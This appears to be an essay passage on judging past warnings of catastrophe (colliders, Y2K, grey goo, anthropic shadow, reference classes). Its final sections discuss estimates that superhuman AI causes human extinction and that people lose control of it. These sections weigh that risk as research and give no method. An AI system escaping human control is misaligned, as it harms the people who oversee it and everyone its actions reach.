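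The colliders' years of safe operation are little evidence against a source that put the risk of disaster at one in a million, because that source expected them to run safely. A source that called disaster likely was wrong, but we know this mainly from the physics.

Wagner's letter should therefore count only slightly against him. It raised a possibility, and physicists answered it with better arguments than they had before. The lawsuit he filed with Sancho is harder to excuse, because the 2003 study had already found the LHC safe. But Giddings and Mangano did not publish the most thorough treatment of stable black holes until three months after the filing.

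The LHC's record also doesn't show that every later collider would be safe. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider* (2016) explains that the relevant astronomical evidence changes considerably at about seven times the LHC's energy, so physicists have to work out the safety case again. A listener who dismissed a warning about such a collider only because the LHC was safe would be skipping that work.

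### The Y2K bug and its repair

From the 1960s, programmers often saved storage space by writing years with two digits, so 1998 became 98. A computer using such dates could mistake 2000 for 1900. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, describes some early errors. In the late 1980s, the retailer Marks and Spencer reportedly rejected a delivery of tinned meat because its stock system read an expiry date in 2000 as 1900. In 1992, a school in Minnesota invited a 104-year-old woman to join a class of four-year-olds. Thomas, a software engineer, had led Deloitte & Touche's international work on the problem.

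Warnings about Y2K ranged from local faults to the end of civilisation. In June 1998 Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired a US Senate committee on the problem, said he did not know whether it would be a "bump in the road" or set off a major worldwide recession, according to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*. The research firm Forrester predicted serious failures in essential systems at 300 of the world's largest corporations, according to the Archives of IT. John Koskinen, who coordinated the US government's response, said that the world as people knew it would have ended if nobody had done any more work on the problem after early 1998. His claim is much harder to test than Forrester's because it depends on what would have happened without that further work.

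Organisations then spent large sums on repairs. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the United Nations and the World Bank had helped to set up, put private spending at $200 billion worldwide. Thomas gives a total of $300 billion to $500 billion but says the evidence is poor. Engineers searched old programs for dates, rewrote them or replaced whole systems, and tested equipment by setting its clock forward. When a Swedish nuclear plant tried this in 1998, the reactor's computers could not recognise the date and shut the reactor down. At a Chrysler factory, the security system stopped anybody from entering or leaving.

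Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Thomas lists dozens of faults, most of them minor. For example, a video shop in New York State charged a customer $91,250 for a film that appeared to be 100 years overdue. In at least one serious case, a laboratory program used in nine British hospitals miscalculated women's ages, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome.

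The economist W. Brian Arthur illustrated this outcome with a parable in his answer to *What Is Today's Most Important Unreported Story?* (2000). Just before the year 1000, a German town hears that rats are coming and hires rat preventers at great expense. No rats appear, and the city fathers complain that they have paid for nothing. The complaint is unfair if the preventers kept the rats away, but anyone selling protection against imaginary rats could claim the same, so the town should find out whether rats came to places that hired nobody.

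### Countries that did little

In *The Y2K scare* (2005), the Australian economist John Quiggin compares places that prepared heavily for Y2K with places that did little. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, less than a year before the deadline, and its head thought only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. Eastern Europe and many poorer countries did even less, as did many schools and small firms in countries with large repair programmes. None of them suffered serious disruption, and Quiggin concludes that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted.

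Quiggin does not deny that the fault was real. He advised repairing the few systems that could not be allowed to stop, and fixing the rest if they failed. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would come during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. When 1999 brought no failures of critical systems, Quiggin argued in the Australian press that 2000 would bring few or none. His forecast deserves credit because he made it in advance, when most officials expected the opposite.

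Defenders of the repair programme suggested that countries like Italy depended less on computers. Quiggin thinks this absurd for a rich country, and adds that places with older machines should have had worse problems. Thomas replies more convincingly that countries that started late benefited from work done elsewhere. Manufacturers had already corrected software they sold worldwide, and automatic tools had cut the cost of repairs from a dollar or two per line of code to a few cents. Early starters had also learned which kinds of equipment were at risk, so late starters could leave the rest alone.

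Italy also spent more than Quiggin's account suggests. Thomas reproduces estimates that it spent $2.5 billion in 1999, or $97 per telephone line. The number of lines is a rough measure of how much technology a country had. The United States spent $195 per line that year, but it had started much earlier, and the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) puts its total at $100 billion, or about $580 per line. The International Y2K Cooperation Center's index of spending, adjusted for the number of automated systems, was $318 in Sweden and $2 in Bulgaria. The Center, too, found no significant difference in outcomes.

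Official reports may omit some of the damage. According to the Senate committee, 32 countries reported no incidents to the Cooperation Center, although reliable news services had described faults in many of them. Companies also had little reason to announce a problem they had quietly fixed. Under-reporting could conceal many small failures, but not a national power cut.

### What the comparison can show

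The comparison is good evidence that countries that spent several times as much as Italy probably gained little from the extra spending, apart from newer computers and better records of what they owned. Italy avoided serious problems with much less work of its own, but it could use tools and corrected software that other countries had paid for.

The comparison between countries cannot show what would have happened if nobody had repaired the Y2K bug, because every country in it had access to other people's repairs. Tests before 2000 show that many systems would have failed, but they don't show whether those failures would have spread from one organisation to another, as they would have had to for the worst warnings to be right.

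Suppose Italy had only a 10% chance of a quiet New Year if the severe warnings about the Y2K bug were right, and a 95% chance if the bug was a minor problem. A quiet New Year then favours the view that the bug was minor by 9.5 to 1. But if there was an even chance that other countries' repairs would have protected Italy anyway, the probability of a quiet New Year on the severe view rises to about 52%, and the ratio falls to 1.8 to 1.

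Some forecasters cannot use this defence. In November 1999 Taskforce 2000, a British body set up to raise awareness of the bug, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the New Year. By then it could account for the repairs made elsewhere, but it still expected trouble, so its warning was a false alarm. In three reports from September onwards, the International Y2K Cooperation Center had predicted few if any serious disruptions, and it deserves credit for that.

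Warnings about embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and other equipment, also did badly. According to the Senate committee, the failure rate forecast in late 1998 and early 1999 was 2% to 3%, but later testing pointed to 0.001%. Thomas cites earlier research in which about 5% of embedded systems failed tests. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found faults in 4% of the 83 that used dates, or about three machines. The figures probably differ so much because some testers counted a wrong date on a display as a failure and others counted only a breakdown. A source that used the higher figures to predict that equipment would stop working greatly overstated the danger.

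Twenty-five years later, Quiggin wrote in *Y2K* that hardly anyone had changed their mind and that nobody had carried out a serious evaluation. An engineer who had worked on laboratory computers replied beneath the article that his team had found faults that would have affected pathology services for millions of patients in Queensland. Both men may be right, since a hospital laboratory needed the repairs much more than an ordinary office did.

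### Grey goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described molecule-sized machines that could build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If a machine takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself, and every copy does the same, there will be about 69 billion after ten hours. Drexler warned that machines able to live on natural materials might spread faster than anyone could stop them and reduce the living world to dust. He gave no date or probability for this outcome, which became known as the grey goo problem.

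The fear reached a much wider public in April 2000, when Bill Joy, a founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. Joy feared that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would produce things that could copy themselves, so one accident or attack could do unlimited damage. He proposed that scientists give up the most dangerous research.

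In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued that factories would not need such machines. They described a fixed system that builds products, perhaps including parts for another factory, from materials, power and instructions that people supply. It could multiply quickly if its owners wanted more factories, but it could not escape and live on leaves. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, says this design would also be simpler and more efficient.

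That makes an accident much less likely, because a manufacturer would have no reason to build a machine that could survive in the wild. Phoenix and Drexler still thought someone might build grey goo deliberately, though with great difficulty, and the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Safe Utilization of Nanotechnology* calls the danger unlikely but possible.

Drexler had a motive to play down the fear, which he complained had hampered rational debate about his field. But the argument about factories doesn't depend on his word, since other engineers can check whether a machine needs to move about and feed itself to make things. His willingness to revise the warning in public also counts modestly in his favour, because a source that never withdraws or narrows a warning gives listeners no sign of which ones it still believes.

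It is too early to score the grey goo scenario as a whole. Nobody has built a general-purpose molecular factory, with or without free-living machines, so we can learn almost nothing from the absence of grey goo about what would happen if somebody did. A source would be easier to score if it had predicted grey goo by a certain year, as Eliezer Yudkowsky did in 1999 for a nanotechnology disaster.

### The scores

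How we score past warnings can change a source's record considerably. Suppose someone said in 1999 that a collider disaster, a Y2K collapse and grey goo each had a 50% chance, while a sceptic gave all three no chance. If we count all three warnings simply as failures, the record favours the sceptic by 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1.

The collider warning keeps its full factor of 2. If the Y2K figure assumed that nobody would repair anything, and repairs had an 80% chance of preventing a collapse, the source should have expected a collapse with a probability of only 10%. That reduces the factor to about 1.1. The grey goo warning had no date, so its factor is 1. Together, the three factors favour the sceptic by about 2.2 to 1, which still counts against the source, but much less than the unadjusted factors would.

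The table scores the main versions of each warning separately, because a source may have given a good version of one warning and a bad version of another.

| Warning | Most likely outcome | How it should count | How certain the score is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A collider will probably destroy the Earth | No danger existed | False alarm, counted in full | Very certain, because of the astronomical evidence |
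| A collider might be dangerous, so physicists should check | No danger existed | Hardly at all | Fairly certain |
| Y2K will cripple countries that have repaired little by late 1999 | No danger on that scale | False alarm, counted in full | Fairly certain, though reports of faults are incomplete |
| Many computers will fail in 2000 unless engineers repair them | Danger averted | Hit | Very certain, because tests and early failures revealed the faults |
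| Society will collapse in 2000 unless engineers repair the computers | Either no danger on that scale or a danger averted | Slightly against the source | Uncertain, because nobody can observe a world without repairs |
| Ordinary nanotechnology will probably release grey goo by accident | Time has not run out, but a safer design is known | Slightly against the source | Moderately certain |
| Somebody may one day build grey goo deliberately | Time has not run out | Not yet | Very certain that no score is possible yet |

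## Whether survivors can learn from failed predictions of extinction

Anyone who looks back at predictions of human extinction will find that they all failed, whether the dangers were real or imaginary. If a collider had turned the Earth into strange matter, for example, nobody would have been left to record that the warning was correct. Perhaps, then, the failures reveal nothing about the people who made the predictions.

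Ryan Briggs pointed out that many people have predicted the end of the world and that, as far as anyone knows, they have always been wrong. The blog Cold Button Issues replies that survivors can discover a doomsday preacher's mistakes but never a success, so "for all we know, doomsday preachers may be great at their job".

### Anthropic shadow

The blog takes the idea from *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010), an article about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcano eruptions. Scientists estimate how often these happen partly from the traces of past ones. But if a disaster had wiped out our ancestors, we wouldn't be here to find its traces. The "anthropic shadow" is the part of the past that we cannot observe because nobody could have survived it.

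The article's simplest model needs two numbers: the probability P that a catastrophe happened during some stretch of the past, and the probability Q that humanity would survive it. In one example, a huge eruption had a 50% chance of happening and humanity had a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 possible histories of the Earth, 500 have no eruption. The other 500 have one, and people survive it in 50 of them. People therefore exist today in 550 histories, and in only 50 of those, or 9%, do they find an eruption in their past. In general,

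P(catastrophe, given that people exist) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

The true chance of 50% is 5.5 times the survivors' estimate of 9%, and the gap widens as the catastrophe becomes deadlier. If nobody could survive it, no survivor would find one in their past, however common such catastrophes were. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history can't give us confidence in any estimate of how likely such an event is.

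This problem applies equally to people who call a danger small and people who warn about it. Ćirković and colleagues criticise Hut and Rees for treating the survival of the Earth and Moon as evidence that colliders are safe. Tegmark and Bostrom avoid the problem in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* by using the ages of planets. If something often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed rather late, which suggests that such destruction is rare.

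### Why survival still counts

The model starts with a known risk and calculates what survivors will see, but a listener judging a warning needs to estimate the risk from what survivors have seen.

Suppose a source put the chance of the eruption at 50% and a critic put it at 10%. They agree that humanity would survive one such eruption in ten, and the listener thinks they are equally likely to be right about the risk. No eruption happens. The table shows 1,000 possible histories for each estimate.

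| | If the source is right | If the critic is right |
|---|---|---|
| No eruption | 500 | 900 |
| Eruption, some people survive | 50 | 10 |
| Eruption, nobody survives | 450 | 90 |
| Histories with people in them today | 550 | 910 |
| Share of those with no eruption | 91% | 99% |

The listener is alive and has seen no eruption. This is true in 500 of the histories where the source is right and 900 of those where the critic is right, so the chance that the source is right is 500 out of 1,400, or about 36%.

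A believer in the shadow reasons that he could not have found himself dead, so he removes the histories without people before giving the source and the critic even odds. No eruption occurred in 91% of the source's remaining histories and 99% of the critic's. Because these shares are so close, his confidence in the source falls only from 50% to 48%. If the eruption had been certain to kill everyone, both shares would be 100% and his confidence would stay at 50%.

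They disagree only about when the even odds apply. The first listener applies them before the danger, so being alive afterwards counts as evidence for the critic, because people remain in 910 of the critic's histories but only 550 of the source's. The believer applies them after removing the histories without people, which discards that evidence. Including it lowers the believer's 48% to the first listener's 36%. The first listener's answer is the same however deadly the eruption is, because it is calculated only from the 500 and 900 histories without an eruption.

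The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the shadow does not bias estimates from the historical record. Life's long survival is evidence that catastrophes able to end it are rare. This cancels the effect of not observing histories that left no survivors, so the true rate is probably close to the observed one.

*Against Anthropic Shadow* (Crisford, 2022) shows the same cancellation in an example without any deaths. On an imaginary planet, each catastrophe may turn the sky permanently from blue to green. People who still see a blue sky will, on average, have had fewer catastrophes than the true rate would suggest. But they shouldn't raise their estimates of the rate to correct for this, because a blue sky is also more likely where catastrophes are rare. Once they have counted the catastrophes in their past, the colour of the sky gives them no further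 information about the rate.

Jonas Moss, commenting on the essay, objected that people can see a green sky but can never observe their own absence. Crisford replied with an example involving two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, points it at his head, pulls the trigger and lives. If his survival is no evidence about which gun he has, he should be equally happy to keep it or swap it for a second round. Yet a player who keeps his gun has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while one who swaps has about a 0.1% chance, because he must use the dangerous gun once. Moss came to agree that the example is a strong argument against taking survival for granted, though he was still uneasy about treating non-existence as something we might have observed.

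The believer's method also treats nearly identical confident predictions very differently. If a source said that everyone would certainly be dead by 2000, anyone alive in 2001 knows that it was wrong, because the prediction allows no survivors. If the source said the chance was 99.9%, the believer excludes the 999 histories in 1,000 in which everyone died and trusts the source as much as before. A difference of 0.1 percentage points should not decide whether a source's record counts against it. Many religious prophecies claim certainty, so even a believer in the shadow has to count them as failures.

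### Theories of observers and other planets

Philosophers disagree about how to reason from one's own existence. Taylor (2023), in *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, uses two of the best-known theories to test the claim that surviving the Cold War is no evidence about nuclear risk. In Taylor's example, the Cold War had a 99% chance of causing extinction if the underlying risk was high and a 10% chance if it was low. The chance of survival was therefore 1% or 90%, so someone who began by thinking high and low risk equally likely should now put the chance of high risk at about 1.1%.

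Under the self-sampling assumption, a person reasons as if he were picked at random from the observers who actually exist. The self-indication assumption also makes universes with more observers more probable from the start. Both lead to 1.1%. They can give different results when the remaining possibilities contain different numbers of people, but survival is informative under both. A commenter on Teruji Thomas's paper describes a rule that would make survival uninformative, in which one first picks a moment in history and then a possible world with people alive at that moment. The commenter doubts that anyone defends this rule.

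Crisford finds one way to defend the anthropic shadow. Suppose a vast number of inhabited planets exist and all face the same risk. Some of them will then have people at our stage of history whether the risk is 50% or 10%, so the existence of such people is no evidence about the risk. If the listener in the eruption example also thinks of himself as a random pick from people at exactly this stage, the believer's 48% is correct. If he thinks of himself as a random pick from everyone who lives before or after the danger, and populations are constant, his answer is about 41%. Under the self-indication assumption, it is 36% again. The defence therefore depends on choosing one narrow group of observers, and it is hard to say which aliens are at the same stage as we are.

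### How much survival can show

Survival is often only weak evidence against a warning. Dynomight (2024), in *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, starts an example just after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and supposes that the crisis had a 25% chance of becoming a nuclear war. If an equally severe crisis has a 4% chance of happening each year, the yearly risk of nuclear war is 1%. At that rate, the chance of going 62 years without one is about 54%, so survival over that period is unsurprising.

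How far the estimate should fall depends on how firmly someone held it. A person who thought the yearly risk might be anywhere from 0% to about 5%, with an average of 1%, should lower it to about 0.64%, while a person who was nearly sure of 1% should lower it only to about 0.99%. Dynomight compares this with someone who juggles chainsaws for a few months, comes to no harm and declares the hobby safe. A friend may fairly answer, "If you'd died, you wouldn't be here," because chainsaws are known to be dangerous and a few months is a short trial.

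A longer record of survival can be powerful evidence. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) conclude from our species' survival for at least 200,000 years that the chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 per year. At that rate, humanity would have had less than one chance in a million of lasting so long. They think survivorship bias is unlikely to affect this limit, but the limit does not cover dangers that our ancestors did not face, such as nuclear or biological warfare.

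Humanity's 200,000 years of survival are evidence against a source that expects a supervolcano to end humanity this century, but at most a few decades of that survival are evidence against a source that expects a new weapon to do so.

### What the shadow can excuse in a source's record

Even if we accept the anthropic shadow, it applies only to events that would leave no observers. Mass starvation in the 1970s, the collapse of the world's computers in 2000, or a bioterror attack with a million casualties would each have left billions of witnesses. None of these happened, and survivors would have been there to see it if one had.

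Failed predictions of nuclear war are still informative, because such a war would probably leave survivors. Suppose a source gives a war a 10% chance, a sceptic gives it none, and one such war in twenty would kill everyone. If no war comes, that evidence favours the sceptic by 1.111 to 1 on the usual calculation, and by 1.106 to 1 after excluding histories without survivors. This correction makes a noticeable difference only when survival is very unlikely.

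Disasters that nearly kill everyone also leave traces. Ćirković and colleagues mention the eruption of Toba 74,000 years ago, which may have left only about 1,000 people alive. If a source says that some kind of disaster often destroys whole species, we can ask why we have found traces of so few near misses. Taylor credits Michael Vassar with a similar argument about nuclear war. If such wars were common and humanity usually recovered, most people would live after the first one and could find its remains.

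Many predictions of extinction also describe what will happen first. A source may say that an engineered plague will kill millions by 2010 and everybody by 2020. If 2010 passes without a plague, the first part has failed, and it counts fully against the source's record because people would have been alive to see either outcome. Only a scenario in which life goes on as usual until everyone dies at once, such as vacuum decay, has no earlier stage to check. If a source switches to such a scenario after the earlier stages fail to appear, it is giving a new warning, and the old one still counts as a failure.

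Critics usually list disasters such as famine, world war, the exhaustion of oil, the Y2K bug, colliders and grey goo. Of these, only a collider disaster or grey goo would clearly have left no survivors. The anthropic shadow, the bias that arises because survivors cannot have extinction in their own past, gives little support even to the collider warnings. Ćirković and colleagues say that it affects estimates based largely on the Earth's own record, whereas the best evidence against dangerous black holes comes from distant white dwarfs and neutron stars.

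Ten failed warnings about unrelated catastrophes, each given a 10% chance, favour a sceptic by 2.9:1. If two of the ten were about extinction, leaving both out reduces the ratio to 2.3:1. If each warning had instead given a 50% chance, leaving out the same two would reduce the ratio from 1,024:1 to 256:1, which is still overwhelming. With a record like this, a listener can reach nearly the same verdict on the source without settling whether survivors can learn from failed predictions of extinction.

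If a source had warned only of sudden and total extinction, and had never claimed certainty, the anthropic shadow could be a reason not to count any of its failed warnings against it. But they wouldn't count in its favor either. A listener would know no more about the source's accuracy than about that of someone giving a first warning, and could still object that the source warns too readily.

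## Which past warnings to compare a new one with

Suppose an agronomist who has never raised an alarm before warns that a new laboratory-made fungus could destroy most of the world's wheat. She has no record of frequent or failed warnings, but a sceptic can still argue that predictions of doom usually fail, so hers probably will too. He is using other people's warnings to set the prior odds that she is right, so his answer depends on whose warnings he uses.

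A reference class is the set of past cases with which someone compares a new case. An insurer pricing a car policy may look at accidents among all drivers in the same city, or only among those of the same age with the same kind of car. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no class is ever clearly the correct one. For car accidents, the choice may change the estimate by only 20% or so, which an insurer can accept. They quote a harder example from Tetlock. In 2015 no country had ever left the euro, so a forecaster estimating whether Greece would leave could have looked at negotiations that broke down, countries that withdrew from international agreements, or countries that had to change their currency. These comparisons are all sensible but may give very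 different probabilities, a difficulty philosophers call the reference class problem.

### The same warning in different classes

The agronomist's warning is a prophecy of doom. It is also a fear about a new technology and, if most plant scientists agree with her, a warning with wide support among specialists. To turn each class into a credence, a listener can use a formula that Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, applies to past inventions:

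credence = (hits + ½) ÷ (cases + 1)

The extra ½ and 1 set the listener's credence at 50% before they have looked at any cases. Without them, a class with no hits would give a credence of zero, however few cases it contained.

| Class | Cases | Real dangers | Credence in the new warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious prophecies of the end of the world | 200 | 0 | 0.2% |
| Fears that a new technology would bring disaster | 40 | 3 | 9% |
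| Warnings of doom that many specialists supported | 4 | 3 | 70% |

The numbers for prophecies and technologies are only illustrative. The four specialist warnings come from a list by Will Petillo in *Memetic Judo #1*: overpopulation, the hole in the ozone layer, climate change and nuclear war. Petillo counts overpopulation as a false alarm and the others as real dangers that people averted or reduced by acting together. He says he wrote the list from memory, and it is so short that two more false alarms would cut the credence from 70% to 50%. With the original four warnings, the credence would be 10% if only catastrophes that happened counted as hits.

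The listener can leave religious warnings out of the comparison, because he knows the agronomist is arguing from experiments that other people can repeat. Even a sceptic may agree. Palladium excludes the Christian movements that awaited the Last Judgment, because they expected Christ to bring a permanent utopia and did not expect technology to destroy society.

A class of past warnings that shares more features with the new one is generally a better guide, but it contains fewer cases. The listener can partly avoid this trade-off by starting with a broad class and treating the new warning's special features as evidence. Suppose 3% of all warnings of catastrophe concern real dangers, and specialists support 60% of those but only 5% of the rest. Their support has a likelihood ratio of 12, which raises the probability that the danger is real from 3% to about 27%. But the listener needs to know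 how often specialists support false alarms, and he can't estimate that from four remembered cases.

### Popular fears about technology

Palladium's reference class consists of popular fears that industrial technology would soon destroy civilisation. The essay finds none during the early Industrial Revolution. From the 1860s some intellectuals worried that coal would run out and industry would collapse, but the public took little notice. The essay describes seven such fears between the First World War and the recent fear of AI: ever more powerful weapons, nuclear explosions and fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, the exhaustion of resources, pollution, and global warming.

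The credence that the formula gives depends on how we divide the same history into cases. With no hits in seven cases, it is about 6%. But someone could reasonably count the two nuclear fears as one case and the four about population and industry as another, which leaves three cases and a credence of 12.5%. Someone else could add five fears that the essay mentions as less popular, including engineered pandemics, grey goo and accidents with particle accelerators, which would lower the credence to about 4%.

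It is also doubtful that all seven were false alarms. In 1932 the former British prime minister Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through air power. That war killed about 7% of Europe's population. Palladium calls this a failed prediction, because the Thirty Years' War had killed a similar share with pikes and muskets, and Europe recovered. Baldwin's prediction was wrong as stated, but a listener who dismissed it in 1932 would have been much more wrong about the following decade than one who believed half of it.

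Palladium itself says that most wealthy countries made industry install filters and treat its waste in the 1970s. So the pollution warning, like the Y2K warning about unrepaired computers, may have helped prevent what it described.

Palladium describes how such fears spread. Intellectuals identify something that would destroy civilisation if it went to an extreme, usually with sound logic and clear assumptions. Some of them then describe vividly how it could happen within a decade or two. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat the story without the caveats, and after twenty or thirty years the public loses interest. If this is right, the failed warnings in Palladium's class are mostly simplified versions. The essay accepts that their failure may have little logical bearing on the careful versions, but adds that careful thinkers are often happy to lend popularisers their authority. A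 listener should therefore compare the fungus warning with other popular fears if he learns about it from a film, and with other scientific papers if he reads the agronomist's paper.

### Four needless regulations out of 88

In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a collection of cases in which authorities ignored early warnings of real dangers. Its editors also asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution, but received no suitable ones. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner tried to find and count false alarms about health and the environment. They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had described as false alarms, mostly in a few works.

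A case qualified only if regulators had acted against a suspected danger and later evidence gave "high confidence" (67% or more) that the danger did not exist.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Destruction of the ozone layer |
| The evidence is unsettled | 32 | Electric blankets |
| No regulator acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
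| Reducing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| The regulation was needless | 4 | Saccharin |

One of the four needless regulations was a label that the United States required on the sweetener saccharin from 1977, after scientists found that it caused bladder cancer in rats. They later concluded that it does not affect humans in the same way. American regulators also delayed food irradiation, which kills bacteria, for years after some animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. A 1981 World Health Organization review found the food safe. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease, to ruin much of the harvest again. The blight returned but did far less damage, probably because the weather had changed.

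The remaining case is the most instructive, because a reference class helped cause the false alarm. In January 1976 a new strain of influenza infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. It resembled the strain that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Scientists had never seen a new strain appear without a major epidemic following, and two theories about the timing of epidemics also suggested that one was due. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. The epidemic never came, and officials stopped the programme after about 40 million people had been vaccinated, because the vaccine seemed to cause a rare nerve disease. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of the disease, including six deaths.

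Every known new strain had caused an epidemic, but the class was small and may have been biased. Scientists were most likely to notice a new strain if it caused an epidemic, so they could easily have missed strains that infected a few people and died out. Hansen and Tickner still think it far from obvious that the decision was wrong, given what scientists knew and how many people might have died. One member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic.

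### Why 4 in 88 is not a false alarm ratio

The figure of 4 false alarms in 88 warnings, or 4.5%, overstates how common false alarms are among all warnings. Hansen and Tickner started with cases that critics had already called needless, and the critics' lists would not include a warning that everybody accepts as correct.

Other choices make false alarms look rarer. Hansen and Tickner were studying regulation, so they excluded alarms that no regulator acted on. This left out some of the clearest mistakes, such as the warning that the MMR vaccine causes autism. Large studies found no link, but the fear did harm by leading many British parents to refuse the vaccine.

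The number of past warnings counted as false alarms also depends on the standard of proof. Hansen and Tickner usually declined to call a warning a false alarm when expert bodies disagreed about the danger, so they classed a third of the cases as unsettled. Good evidence that something is harmless is hard to obtain. They note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had placed only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans".

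The same 88 cases can therefore yield very different shares of false alarms. If we count only the 28 real risks and the 4 needless regulations, the share is 12.5%. If we add the 11 unregulated alarms and assume they were all false, it rises to 35%. If the 32 unsettled cases also proved harmless, it would be 63%. We could learn little about warnings of global catastrophe from any of these figures, since most of the cases concern things like hair dye, food additives and pesticides.

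Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, concluded from the same cases that concerns about false positives are not a reasonable argument against precaution. Hansen and Tickner add that false alarms are few compared with real dangers that authorities ignored. The count can't support either claim, because it doesn't include a fair sample of warnings or of ignored dangers. But it does give good reason to distrust lists of false alarms, because nearly a third of the cases that critics had listed were real risks, including asbestos in schools and lung cancer from second-hand smoke.

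### Counting catastrophes instead of warnings

A listener can avoid some of these problems by asking how often catastrophes happen, whether or not anyone warned of them. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt did this in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*. He combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and compared each death toll with the world population at the time.

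Since 1500, eleven events have each killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, all of them epidemics, wars or famines. The chance of such an event is therefore about 2% per year, or about 40% over 25 years. Steinhardt found that events ten times as deadly are about a tenth as frequent, so the chance of an event that kills 10% of humanity is about 0.2% per year, or 5% over 25 years.

These figures are evidence against the claim that doom never comes, at least if "doom" includes the death of one person in a hundred. They are less useful for judging a particular warning, such as the agronomist's, because one kind of famine with one cause can account for only a small part of the total.

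The choice of period also matters. Among events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity, Steinhardt counts nine famines in the first half of the twentieth century and only one in the second half. He thinks better food production and storage may explain the fall. If so, a rate based on five centuries overstates the risk of famine today. Records of the earlier centuries are also poorer, so some disasters are probably missing.

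We also can't extend the pattern to human extinction. If events that killed everyone were a tenth as frequent as those that killed 10% of people, they would have a 0.02% chance of happening each year, which is far too high given how long our species has survived.

Steinhardt points out that many inventions have appeared and none has caused a catastrophe of this size, so a technology's newness is little reason for alarm. He suggests looking for what past catastrophes have in common. They began on a very large scale, as droughts do, could spread by copying themselves, as diseases do, or were carried out by organised groups. A laboratory-made fungus that spreads by itself therefore belongs with diseases, unlike a new kind of tractor. This seems a better way to choose a comparison class than going by how frightening something sounds or how new it is. But it relies on a theory of what causes catastrophes,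 so someone with a different theory will choose other cases.

### Several classes for one risk

An estimate can depend heavily on the choice of reference class. Freitas-Groff used several kinds of past event to estimate the probability that AI more capable than humans will cause human extinction by 2070. His estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined and interpreted those events. The table gives his weighted averages for a fifty-year period.

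| What he compared AI with | Probability |
|---|---|
| Known threats to human survival, such as asteroids and biological weapons | 0.005% |
| Accidents involving AI systems so far | 0.07% |
| Serious defects in consumer products | 2.3% |
| Earlier inventions that might have seemed threatening | 3.9% |
| The effect of a newly capable species on other species | 6.7% |

Even within one class, the result depends heavily on how Freitas-Groff counted. About half of all species of large animals died out soon after humans reached them, which suggests a probability of 50% if humans are the only comparison. But humans are one of eight species of great ape, and he knew of no other that had driven a species to extinction, so averaging over great apes gives about 6%. Averaging over some 450 species of primate gives 0.1%.

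The result for inventions also depends on how they are grouped. When Freitas-Groff sorted the threatening ones into about nine categories, the formula gave 5%. When he counted about eighty separate inventions, it gave 0.6%. None had caused extinction, so the result depended entirely on how many cases he counted and on the 50% starting credence. He accepts that the starting credence strongly affects the result, and says the figure should perhaps be treated as an upper limit because it leaves out everything else we know.

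He also had to average the classes. The ordinary average of all the fifty-year estimates is about 3.8%, while the geometric average, which is less sensitive to a few high values, is about 0.03%.

Critics call this kind of dispute reference-class tennis, in which each side answers the other's comparison with one of its own. Freitas-Groff thinks the objection is partly right but not decisive, because some classes are more plausible than others and a spread of estimates can still exclude extreme views. Most of the classes he considered gave some reason for concern but did not support a probability above one half. It also helps to know which comparison an estimate relies on. For example, anyone who gives a high probability of extinction from AI is probably thinking of what humans did to other animals, so a critic can ask whether AI resembles humans in the relevant ways.

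That is a reasonable defence of the method, but the range is too wide to settle most of the disagreement. Freitas-Groff calls his work rough, says it needed many subjective judgements, and encourages readers to adjust the results.

### When no class fits

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that no reference class exists for human extinction caused by AI. They consider three proposed classes: animal extinctions, past transformations such as the Industrial Revolution, and accidents that killed many people. They think none of these helps us judge the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone can build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

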